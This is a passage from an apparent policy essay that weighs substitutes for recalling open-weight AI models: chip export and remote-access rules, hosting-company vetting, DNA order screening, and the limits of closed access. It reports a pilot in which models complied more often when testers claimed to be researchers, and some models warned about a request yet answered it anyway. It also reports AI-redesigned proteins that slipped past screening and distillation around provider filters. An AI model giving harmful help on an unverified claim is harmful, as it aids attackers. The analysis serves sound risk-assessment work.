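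Just Security is more doubtful about export controls in general. It argues that they can gain time and still impose real delays on sensitive military technology, but are unlikely to succeed once open models have spread innovation around the world. Its argument is mainly about which country leads in AI. A control that fails to keep China behind might still stop a small hostile group from renting the computers it needs.

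### Hosting services and computing power

The largest open models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each took up half a byte, roughly as in gpt-oss-120b, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, and a user would need at least 18 data-center chips with 80 GB of memory each. Most people would have to rent the chips or use a company that hosts the model. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

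A hosting company can do some of what a closed provider does. It can check its customers, look for signs of misuse, and close an account when it learns that a customer has become hostile. This is probably the nearest thing to recall after publication, because it works however late the customer's intent changes. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported that American officials were considering making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability would give hosts a reason to watch their customers more closely or to stop offering those models.

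A customer who loses one host can look for another, perhaps in a country where hosts vet their customers less strictly. A state with its own data center needs no host. Smaller models also keep improving, so someone who turns hostile in 2031 may be able to get the same abilities from a model that runs on a single machine.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who takes a dangerous model off the download sites also offer a safer replacement, so that people stop using the old version. Fewer people would then still have the dangerous model if they later turned hostile, but anyone who wanted to keep a copy still could.

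The US government has recently gone further in controlling computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that sell large amounts of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose parents are based, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule took effect on November 19.

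The rule is mainly meant to stop the companies it restricts from training advanced models, which takes far more computing power than running them. A hostile group that only wants to use weights it already has may never buy enough computing power to attract attention. The rule also sorts customers by country, so it would not catch an American biologist who turned violent.

Officials can use the rule to respond to some changes of government. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. If a friendly government fell, officials could quickly stop new deliveries. But chips already in the country would stay there, as Iran's F-14s did after 1979, and a government that had saved a model would probably have enough chips to run it.

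### Screening DNA orders

A biological attacker may need to order DNA, whichever model gave the instructions. A supplier that checks both the sequence and the customer can refuse the order years after the model's release. Screening can therefore stop people who decide to do harm only after the release, as well as people who never used AI.

Suppliers can improve their checks as AI improves, even though developers can't repair every copy of an open model. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed the corresponding DNA. Software makers then updated their products, and the new versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

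Screening fails if one supplier is careless. In the MIT study that Amodei cites, nearly all of the 38 suppliers filled a dangerous order. Even if each supplier independently refused such orders 95 percent of the time, a buyer who tried all 38 would have an 86 percent chance of finding one willing to sell. Suppliers could remove much of this risk by telling one another about refused orders.

Even thorough screening might miss a scientist such as Bruce Ivins, who had a legitimate reason to work with anthrax. A state laboratory may be able to avoid screening by making its own DNA. Screening also does nothing about cyberattacks, where the nearest equivalent is fixing software before attackers reach it.

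### How much control closed access really gives

Advocates of recall usually compare open weights with a closed model whose provider stops dangerous users. That comparison overstates the closed model's advantage if thieves can copy its weights or hostile users can hide from the provider.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's weights. Nobody can recall stolen weights, just as nobody can recall published ones. However, the thief may want to keep them secret, so theft by one government is less dangerous than release to everybody. The difference may be small if capable states are the main concern.

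A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, some of Fable's abilities reached the public as open weights.

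The article also suggests that Anthropic's filters may have limited the damage. The filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so the copied answers would have contained little about hacking. This might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work. But any such protection lasted only about three months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with a hacking score of 81 percent even after Moonshot's cut.

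Many adversaries don't need a copy of the weights. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary may be able to get controlled technical information through a public website or programming interface. False identities make this easier. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. Anthropic does not offer Claude in North Korea. It closed the accounts it found, but only after the operatives had used them.

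The hardest case is a genuine customer, using their real name, whose intentions have changed. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot shows how easily such a person could mislead a model. It collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open and four closed. The questions covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, and testers asked each question with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher. Compliance rose from 17 percent when the stated purpose was harmful to 42 percent when the tester claimed to be a researcher.

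About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. In 15 percent, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway. The testers asked each question only once and did not argue with refusals, so a determined user would probably have received more help.

A higher rate for researchers is partly reasonable, since some people who ask about explosives do study them. But the models had no evidence beyond the user's claim. A biologist who turned hostile would not need to invent a reason for asking, because their real job would still be a plausible one.

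The pilot tested how models respond to a single request. A closed provider can also compare a customer's questions over several months, ask for proof of employment, or act on a warning from the police. The pilot is therefore strong evidence against relying on refusals, but weaker evidence against closed access as a whole.

These weaknesses reduce the advantage of keeping a model closed. If the provider stopped only one in five hostile groups instead of half, the chance that at least one could use the model would be 37 percent, compared with 44 percent for published weights. A substitute for recall would then have to lower the risk by only seven percentage points to match a closed model.

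### Using several measures together

The UK AI Security Institute thinks no current method can guarantee safety, but several together can meaningfully reduce the risk. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel similarly put their hopes in a combination of technical safeguards, better-prepared societies and new standards.

If filtering, checks by hosting companies and DNA screening each independently stopped half of the groups that turn hostile, one in eight of those groups would get past all three. In the worked example, the chance that at least one hostile group could use the weights would fall from 44 percent to about 7 percent, well below the closed provider's 25 percent.

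The measures are unlikely to be independent, because the same skills and resources help a group get past all of them. A state laboratory can replace missing knowledge, run the model on its own chips and make its own DNA. If a tenth of the 200 groups could get past every measure in this way, the chance would be about 12 percent. Those 20 groups would account for nearly half of the remaining danger and would also be able to do the most harm.
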